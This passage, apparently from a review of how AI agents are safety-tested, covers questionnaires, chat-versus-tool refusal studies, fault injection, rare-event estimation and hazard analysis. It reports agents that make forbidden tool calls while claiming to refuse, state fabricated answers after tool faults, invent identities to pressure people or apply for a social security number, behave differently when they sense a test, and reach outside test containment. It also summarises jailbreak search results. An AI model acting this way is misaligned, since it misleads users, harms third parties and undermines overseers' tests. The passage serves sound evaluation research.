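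The sample is small, the model is old, and a broken procedure doesn't always cause harm. An agent that skips a required calculation tool may still get the sum right. But a tester who checks only the outcome would also miss more serious violations. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for tasks that an agent completes by bypassing authorisation, inventing a confirmation or giving a customer the wrong policy.

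A record of every step would show such violations, but a grader would still have to consider the steps together to catch something like the sales report leak.

### Asking a model what it would do

Some safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, or which action is right, without having it act. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers are unlikely to represent the behaviour of an agent built on the same model. One question the paper discusses casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained.

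Drawing conclusions about agents from these answers takes two assumptions. The answers must generalise from the bare model to the model inside a harness, and the behaviour must generalise across real situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the harness, which changes four things:

- The inputs are longer and messier. A questionnaire might state that the company will replace the model tomorrow, then ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. An agent would find the same news in an office email, among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy.
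- The outputs are less restricted. A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options and often spells out their consequences. An agent assembles its own plan from small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- The interaction continues. An agent sees what its action did and adapts, and the harm may become clear only later.
- The processing differs. The harness may prompt the model to plan, and may supply memories from earlier work.

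They argue that questionnaires therefore lack *construct validity*, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A questionnaire about extraversion has construct validity if people who score high on it behave in a more outgoing way. A safety questionnaire could have some construct validity if it reliably identified, across several harnesses and situations, models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

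The four differences give good reason to doubt the answers, but they don't prove the answers wrong, because a difference may not matter. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that the question is still empirical.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how nine models behaved in nine evaluations and asked each model to predict its own results. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

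The table shows how well different predictions matched the measured behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
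| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

A model's answers about itself were no more accurate than its answers about AI agents in general, so they probably reflect common knowledge about AI assistants. Its answers about itself were also too favourable. When the behaviour was harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Frontier models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

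Tests of behaviour, like questionnaires, work poorly when they cover the wrong situations. When Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured the model's behaviour in them, the correlation was only 0.14.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers asked agents about their commitment to their rules just before testing their conduct. Agents based on three models expressed a strong commitment in every run, but then broke the rules under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Since every agent gave much the same answer, the researchers couldn't use the answers to tell which runs would go wrong. A more specific question might have worked better, but they did not try one.

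### Refusing in chat and acting through tools

Researchers can also give a model the same request twice, once in a chat and once with tools that could carry it out. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) did this most carefully in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a test suite that pairs each request with suitable tools, and changed the instructions around each request while keeping its wording fixed. The table shows how often eight open models refused.

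| Model | Chat without tools | Tools visible, with an instruction to reply in words | Instruction to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
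| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |

Every model refused less often with tools than in chat, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The chat results poorly predicted which models would keep refusing. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused about 94% of requests in chat, but with tools one refused 10% and the other 78%.

Part of the drop came from the mere presence of the tools, even though the models had instructions to reply in words. Telling a model it was an agent without showing it any tools made little difference. The models still detected the harm, since Rodríguez and colleagues could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones from the models' internal activity. But with tools present, a request had to register as more harmful before the model refused it.

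The comparison isn't perfect. An AI judge scored the chat replies, while a program looked for particular tool calls in the other condition, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning where they could.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took the harmful requests that five open models had refused in chat and gave the models matching requests with tools. Between 10% and 52% of these led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model, though the wording of the requests changed along with the tools. Command R 7B had the lowest rate because it rarely called tools, not because it was especially careful. It called a tool for only 11% of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

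In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models and found that a model could refuse in words and still make a forbidden tool call in the same run. One model called tools to fetch and export protected records while replying that it had to follow data-protection rules. When the standing instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in words (79%), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these models may have fetched the data and only then decided to withhold it from the user. A tester who read only the replies would have counted all of these refusals as safe.

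The standing instructions also strongly affected the calls themselves. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when the instructions stressed safety and in 16% when they encouraged tool use. A score measured under one set of instructions may therefore not apply to a product that gives the same model different instructions.

A harness can also make a model more cautious. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), researchers automatically searched for wordings that would get GPT-5.2 to comply with harmful requests. Inside a scientific harness called CACTUS, the model's refusal rate rose from 10% to 40%, and the attack's success rate fell from 56% to 36%. So testers can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed amount from chat results.

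All these experiments used requests that were harmful from the start, so they concern misuse. Overreach begins with a request that the agent should accept, so a chat test has no refusal to score. Gupta and colleagues scored only the tool calls that a model generated, without executing them, which shows that a short test can detect part of the problem if it includes tools.

### Why skill at single tool calls is not enough

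An agent that refuses harmful requests and calls each tool correctly may still fail at a whole task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on 19 benchmarks for agents. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, the best models are good at choosing a tool and filling in its parameters for a single call. They are much worse at tracking changes over several turns, planning a long series of calls, and deciding whether to call a tool at all.

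A test of a single call removes most of these difficulties because the tester has already decided when to make the call and put the necessary facts in the prompt. In real use, a person may leave out a required detail, and the review reports that models then tend to invent a plausible value instead of asking. A correctly formatted call with an invented date can look successful until a later step depends on that date.

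One example in the review is TravelPlanner, a test in which a model has to plan a trip that satisfies many constraints at once. GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often. A later reasoning model reached about 10%, and the best system that added outside programs to check the plan reached about 65%. These models are now old, so the scores matter less than the gap between how often a model meets individual constraints and how often it produces an acceptable plan.

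Multiplying the separate success rates, as with the steps of a long task, explains some of that gap. Albayaydh and colleagues do not compare success on the whole task with that product, which would be needed to show that something more serious is happening. They do report that agents lost track of constraints as the number grew, and of the overall plan while working on one part of it. Both problems would make the actual success rate lower than the product.

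### Does failure accelerate?

The review also makes the stronger claim that the chance of a long run staying free of errors "falls off faster than a constant-hazard model would predict". It attributes this to agents having little ability to detect and undo an early error.

That explanation doesn't support the claim, because a run stops being error-free at its first error, and the agent can recover only after that. The constant-hazard model also already assumes that agents never recover. Failure accelerates only if errors become more likely as the run goes on.

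Albayaydh and colleagues did not fit a hazard curve, and one of their main pieces of evidence matches a constant hazard well. They cite METR's early finding that agents almost always succeeded on tasks that take a human less than about four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. With a constant hazard, an agent with the 59-minute horizon of March 2025 would succeed on 95% of four-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

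Another result in the review is better evidence that a longer history itself lowers performance. Web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks fell below 10% when researchers placed the same tasks in a longer history, even though the relevant information was still available to the model. The agents mostly forgot their objective or got stuck in loops. Like Zhao's arithmetic experiments, this suggests that a test made of isolated prompts can overestimate how well an agent will do the same work late in a run. But the result doesn't establish how the hazard changes from step to step, so the review doesn't show that agents fail faster than a constant hazard would predict, though that may be true.

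### When isolated prompts are enough

The most obvious advantage of isolated prompts is their low cost. Cartagena and Teixeira ran about 17,500 short tests in two days for roughly $120, less than a cent each. The review reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents on longer tasks, spent about $40,000 on some 21,000 runs, nearly $2 each. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed. By the rule of three, it takes three million tests without a failure to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million. At these prices, that would cost about $20,000 with short runs and $5.7 million with long ones.

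Short tests are also easy to repeat. A developer can run the same prompts before and after a change and attribute most of the difference to the change. In a long task, one different choice near the start can lead two attempts into situations that are hard to compare.

Short, controlled tests produced much of the best evidence against relying on chat tests. They also help to locate faults. If an agent fails a whole task, the cause might be its tools, its memory, its plan or the task itself. Albayaydh and colleagues suggest that malformed tool calls point to badly described tools, while failures that appear only in longer tasks point to how the agent's history is handled. Rodríguez and colleagues changed one part of a short prompt at a time, so they could separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being told to use it.

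A failure on an isolated prompt is also more informative than a pass. If a model gives dangerous instructions in a single reply, its developer has a problem to fix, whatever harness the model runs in. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that even questionnaires may be valid tests of narrow risks that arise only in chat.

Isolated prompts can be sufficient for predicting failures in use when the three assumptions nearly hold:

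- Additivity nearly holds if any harm would be visible in a single output.
- Independence nearly holds if runs are short and each input arrives fresh, without memories, a growing history or files that the system itself has changed.
- Coverage nearly holds if testers can sample real inputs, and if the system's own actions don't create new kinds of input.

A program that sorts customers' messages into ten folders, reading each message separately, nearly meets all three conditions. So does a chatbot that answers single questions about opening hours. The calendar agent meets none of them.

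For systems in between, a developer can check the assumptions with a moderate number of whole runs. If isolated prompts give a failure rate of 0.1% per step and a typical run has five steps, about 0.5% of runs should fail, or ten in 2,000. About ten failures would support using isolated prompts to test routine changes, although it could not rule out a failure caused by a combination that occurs once in a million runs. Forty failures would mean that the steps interact or that the prompts don't represent real use. The developer would need to repeat the check after giving the system a memory or another tool, since either could create interactions that the first 2,000 runs didn't contain.

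## Which tests can find them, and what are their limits?

A developer who runs the calendar agent on 2,000 whole tasks may find that it fails more often than expected from tests of isolated prompts. The developer can't tell from the total which steps combined to cause the failures, or use it to estimate the rate of failures as rare as one in a million. Several methods address these questions. Each drops at least one of the three assumptions behind linear testing but adds its own.

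| Method | What the tester does | Assumption no longer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-run testing | Lets the agent finish tasks in a simulated environment, and scores the route as well as the result | Additivity and independence |
| Combination testing | Makes every pair or triple of listed conditions occur together | Coverage, for the listed conditions |
| Staged estimation | Saves runs that are partway to a failure and restarts from them | Independence |
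| Fault injection | Breaks a tool or falsifies its result midway | Coverage, for the chosen faults |
| Hazard analysis | Works back from an unacceptable outcome to actions that could cause it | Additivity, and coverage by past inputs |

### Whole runs in a simulated environment

To test the calendar agent this way, a tester builds a working calendar and mailbox with invented contacts, then repeats these steps:

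1. Reset the environment to a known state and give the agent its task.
2. Let it run until it stops or reaches a limit on time or length.
3. Record every tool call and result, and the final state of the calendar and mailbox.
4. Score the outcome, for instance whether the user has a free morning and still has a doctor's appointment.
5. Score the route, checking each action against the earlier ones as well as by itself.

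The agent builds its own history, so the tester doesn't have to assume that step 40 is as safe as step 1. Both authorisation benchmarks described earlier work roughly this way. The test still covers real use only to the extent that its starting tasks resemble real ones.

Programs can do some of the scoring. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) borrows three techniques from software engineering: traces that record a run, assertions that check the record, and mocks that replace the model's replies with fixed ones. A tester can use a mock to force a request to delete an appointment and see whether the harness blocks it. To measure how often the model would make that request, the tester has to run the real model.

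### Lessons from the joint testing exercise

Government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission jointly tried out whole-run testing, mainly to learn how to do it well. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

One part, led by Singapore, tested two models for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Human reviewers and AI judges read each full trajectory. One model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. In an earlier exercise that tested conversations instead of agents, the highest pass rates were about 99%, but the models and tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The agents could fail a harmless task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly, so a low pass rate partly reflects incompetence.

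Seah and colleagues conclude that an agent's trajectory matters as much as the outcome, since its reasoning can be unsafe even when no harm follows. They also recommend agreeing in advance on what counts as a pass. Reviewers disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Another part, led by UK AISI, gave two models hacking challenges and varied the test settings. It produced several practical lessons:

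- **Repeat each task.** On a suite of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 in some of its ten attempts but not in others. For the other model the number was 39. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
- **Allow runs to be long enough.** Doubling the maximum length of a run produced almost no extra successes for these models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the work, warns that a low limit could hide what more capable models can do.
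- **Check that the environment works.** A keyword search found signs of faults in the test computers in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.
- **Check that a restriction restricts.** When testers took away the tool for running Python programs but left Python installed, the agents often ran it from the command line instead.

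### Covering combinations of conditions

A whole-run test may never include the combination that causes a failure. Suppose a tester can switch ten conditions on or off, such as whether the mail server rejects large files and whether the agent's history undergoes compaction. Trying every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests, but six are enough to cover every pair:

1. In the first test, switch all ten conditions off.
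2. For each condition, choose three of the other five tests and switch it on in those. Give every condition a different group of three, which is possible because there are exactly ten such groups.

Any two conditions are then on together in at least one test, because any two groups of three drawn from five tests must overlap. Each is also on without the other in at least one test, because the two groups differ. The first test covers the case in which both are off.

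A plan like this is called a *covering array*. Thirteen tests can cover all eight settings of every triple of the ten conditions. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists programs that build larger arrays, including ACTS and PICT. The last few combinations can take a large share of the tests. In a comparison by *SeqTG* (2026), two standard programs used about 40% of their tests to cover the final 10% of pairs.

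The agent described earlier publishes a confidential file only when three uncommon conditions occur together, which happens in one run in a million. If the tester has listed those conditions, at least one of the 13 tests will include all three.

*TestifAI* (2026) points out that the method works only if few conditions interact at once. The evidence that few do comes from ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues (2004), whom *SeqTG* cites, found that combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures they studied, but they limited this conclusion to software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events.

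Agent failures often fall outside that limit. In the leaked sales report example, whether anything leaks depends on the order of the two steps. The number of conditions can also be large. The loss of the PocketOS database involved about five, and some of the harness failures described earlier appeared only when three updates were combined.

Agent failures can also depend on chance, so each test has to be repeated. If three conditions together cause a failure in only 10% of runs, a tester needs 29 runs with that combination for a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating all 13 tests 29 times takes 377 runs, far fewer than the 29,696 needed to repeat all 1,024 combinations. Combination testing therefore looks useful for finding agent failures in relatively few runs, but passing it is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for ordinary software.

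### Estimating rare failures in stages

Combination testing forces rare conditions to occur, so it can't show how often they would occur naturally. To estimate that, a tester can divide a rare failure into more common stages. If a run must reach state A, then state B, before it fails, then

P(failure) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(failure | A and B)

where P(B | A) is the chance of reaching B among runs that have already reached A. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a method based on this formula, called multilevel splitting. Because each rate is measured in runs that have passed the earlier stages, the stages don't have to be independent.

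Suppose each of the three chances is 1 in 100:

1. Start 10,000 runs from the beginning. About 100 reach A. Save the complete state of each one at that moment.
2. Start 10,000 runs from the saved states, 100 from each. About 100 reach B. Save those states too.
3. Start 10,000 runs from the new saved states. About 100 end in the failure.
4. Multiply the three measured rates, which gives one in a million.

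This takes 30,000 runs, while direct sampling would need about 100 million to see 100 failures. The staged estimate has a typical error of about 17%, compared with 10% for those 100 million direct runs, even if all the saved states at a stage are equally likely to lead to failure. Direct sampling would still need about 34 million runs to match the staged estimate's precision.

The estimate is valid only under certain conditions:

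- **The saved state is complete.** It must include the agent's history and memory, the files and databases, and anything else that could affect what happens next. A restored agent whose login has expired is no longer in the same situation.
- **The restarted runs behave like the originals.** They need the same model and settings, with fresh randomness each time.
- **The tester keeps the proportions.** Restarting only from the most alarming states would make the failure look too common, unless the tester corrects for the choice.
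- **Every route to the failure passes through the stages.** If the agent sometimes fails without reaching A, the estimate leaves out those failures.

The tester also needs varied saved states. If all the runs in the last stage start from two unusual states, the result may be far off even with many runs.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) give each unfinished text a weight to keep the proportions right. A tester might apply their method to an agent by starting 100 runs, two of which include a rejected email. To test the rare case more often, the tester continues 50 copies from those two runs and 50 from the other 98. Each copy in the rare group has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of them fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

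Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average no matter how the tester groups the unfinished texts, though poor grouping makes it less precise. They tested the method on text generation, where the saved state is the text so far. Restarting an agent from a saved state also requires restoring its environment, which is impossible once the agent has emailed a real person.

The stages can also be hard to define. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give the example of an agent whose tool calls together delete important data. The deletion either happens or doesn't, and a run may show no obvious sign that it is halfway there. The ideal measure of progress would be the chance of failure from each point, but calculating that would mean solving the original problem.

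Yang and colleagues avoid stages by altering a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. They sample from the copy, then weight each result by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For one family of events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. The models had at most about 2.6 billion parameters and produced only text, so the savings may not carry over to a modern agent with tools.

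### Breaking tools on purpose

Fault injection also starts partway through a run, but the tester creates the unusual situation instead of waiting for it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice of deliberately causing failures in working systems to Netflix, whose engineers used it to check that their service could withstand them.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) applied it to agents that answer questions using files, databases and a local web server. At a chosen tool call in each task, the researchers introduced one of nine faults, such as denied access or a result with missing rows. Some faults could clear up on a retry, and others were permanent. Each of the 30 tasks had another route to the correct answer. The researchers tested four agents in 2,100 runs with planned faults. The table shows the results for four kinds of fault.

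| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

The most dangerous fault was misleading partial data, which looked most like a successful result. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. To confirm the cause, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents gave a false answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned a plain refusal. A test suite in which tools either work or visibly fail would miss much of this problem.

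The figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered. In some cases, for instance, the result already had only one row. Testers need to check that a fault took effect before they credit an agent with handling it.

Testers also have to decide which faults to use. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its mix of faults on problems reported for 1,774 public tool projects. With these faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of two related models kept no greater share of its original score than the smaller one. But people are more likely to report a lasting fault than one that disappears, and 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, so Iannillo and colleagues treat the mix as a stress test.

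An agent that relies on a false tool result may have ignored evidence against it or failed to check in time, and the two mistakes call for different remedies. In He, Dong and colleagues' *SSCBench* (2026), a tool might report that it had changed a flight booking when it hadn't. Some agents looked up the booking before telling the user it had changed, and some did so only afterwards. In 44 runs, the agent relied on a false result and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of those runs. In the other 27, the agent hadn't checked in time.

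Fault injection measures what an agent does after a fault, so a tester who wants a failure rate also needs to know how often the fault occurs. If a tool returns partial data in one of every 1,000 runs, and the agent then gives a false answer 38% of the time, this fault alone will cause about 38 false answers in 100,000 runs.

### Working back from unacceptable outcomes

The methods so far require testers to know which tasks, conditions or faults to try. Hazard analysis can supply the list. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts from losses that people want to prevent. *RL-STPA* (2026) divides it into five steps, which could apply to the calendar agent like this:

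1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The user could miss medical care. The hazard is that an appointment disappears without the user's knowledge.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The user instructs the agent, the agent changes the calendar, and information flows back through tool results and the agent's messages.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The agent deletes an appointment that the user needs.
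4. **Find out how each could happen.** The entry might read only "Dr Lee, 11:00", or compaction might have removed an instruction to leave medical appointments alone.
5. **Write safety requirements.** The harness must get the user's approval before any deletion, and the final message must list every change.

For the third step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of ways an action can be unsafe. The table applies the checklist to the request for approval.

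| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent deletes the entry without asking |
| Incorrect | It asks about a different entry |
| Mistimed | It asks a minute before the appointment |
| Wrong sequence | It emails the clinic to cancel, then asks |
| Prolonged | It treats one approval as covering later deletions |
| Stopped early | It stops waiting before the user replies |

Each row could be turned into a test of a whole run. None of the failures described requires a tool to break, so STPA can find harmful combinations of parts that work as designed.

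Researchers have recently applied STPA to several systems that use language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* analyses what could go wrong when data scientists modify models that call outside services. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers how people could lose control of advanced AI. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines an AI tool that itself performs hazard analysis. That paper's list of hazards includes a report being emailed before anyone has resolved its errors, and a doctored description steering the tool's analysis.

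The work involved in STPA grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 control actions could yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Language models can help list them, but a person still has to judge which matter and notice what the model left out. STPA is also a worst-case analysis and gives no probabilities. The hardest part of applying it to agents may be listing the control actions, because few analysts would have thought to include "invents an online identity to put pressure on a volunteer", which Mythos 5 did in the AISI incident.

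### What the Singapore Consensus recommends

More than 100 researchers, developers and officials from 13 countries contributed to Casper and Mindermann (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its companion report on agents contains several recommendations about testing:

- Set the conditions for release according to how independently the agent works, how sensitive its field is and what it can do.
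- Have outside evaluators test it in realistic environments that change as it acts.
- Test agents together, even if each one has passed its own tests.
- Keep attacking the system in tests as its abilities develop, including through its tools and suppliers.
- After release, monitor the agent for changes in behaviour without relying on its own reports, and keep copies of its memory so that the operator can undo harmful changes.

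The main report adds that evaluators should publish the system's version, its environment, the task, the method used to draw out the behaviour and the criteria for success. They should also state the assumptions that link the test to a real risk. These details would help readers see, for example, whether a failure rate comes from ordinary tasks or from tasks designed to tempt the agent.

Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that some practices are more mature than others, and that those for groups of agents are among the least developed. Testing agents from different companies together is difficult, partly because the companies want to protect commercial secrets. The recommendations state what experts agree on, and the report contains little evidence of how many failures each practice prevents.

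### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

A search such as AutoElicit proves that a failure can happen but is little help in estimating how often it happens in ordinary use. Covering arrays and injected faults have the same limit, because they make unusual situations more common than they normally are.

The worst failure that testers find is usually milder than the worst one possible. Casper and Mindermann describe it as a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Testers who search for the worst failures can therefore overestimate how often an agent fails and underestimate how badly it could fail. To estimate frequency, testers need a fair sample of real tasks or a valid staged method.

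### Errors by AI judges

Long trajectories are slow for people to read, so testers often use AI judges. In the joint exercise, one judge's ratings differed from those of human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers. In one case, a judge recorded an "outright refusal" even though its own notes described the agent starting the harmful task.

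A judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of 10,000 runs, and a judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 5% of the good runs. The judge will report 90 real failures and 495 false ones. The measured failure rate will be nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the reported failures will be false.

AI judges do better when the question is easy to check. Kaynar and colleagues found that two AI judges agreed 94% of the time when comparing a final answer with a known correct one, but only 67% of the time when naming the kind of failure in a run. Where possible, a program should check facts such as whether a file still exists, and people should review a sample of both passes and failures.

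### Artificial tests and models that notice them

A simulation can make an agent fail for reasons that don't exist in real use. In the joint exercise, an imitation of GitHub didn't support a common way of searching by user, so agents that used the real site's format got errors. A simulation can also make an agent look safer than it is by omitting real obstacles, such as an impatient colleague or a calendar that is a week out of date.

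Some models recognise that they are being tested. Casper and Mindermann describe an Apollo Research evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 in which the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluators could not treat its good behaviour as reliable evidence.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. An agent in the joint exercise created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as a simulation and urging responsible use. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real. A tester who subtracts a fixed amount for "test awareness" could therefore correct the result in the wrong direction. Making the environment more realistic helps, as does checking whether behaviour changes when the tester adds or removes signs of a test.

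### Results that expire

Changing an agent's model or harness can make earlier test results out of date. The agent's behavior can also change without an update, because it saves memories and its surroundings keep changing. Casper and Mindermann therefore call for repeated assessment after release instead of a single approval.

Repeating every test after every change would often cost too much. A developer could instead rerun the scenarios that revealed past failures, along with a fresh sample of ordinary tasks. By the rule of three, 300 ordinary runs without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but a new failure rarer than that could still go unnoticed.

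### Tests that do harm

Making a test more realistic can make it more dangerous. The joint exercise's organisers wrote imitation tools so that a mistake couldn't affect anyone outside, accepting that this made the tests less realistic. In the AISI incident, the agents had real internet access and used it against real people.

Testers can reduce the risk by copying real services into a closed network, using invented people and money, and watching runs as they happen. The agent may still find a connection the testers overlooked, as Anthropic's models did in the company's security exercises. Testers therefore need to check the containment before they start the agent, for example by running a simple program that tries to reach the internet from every machine in the simulation.
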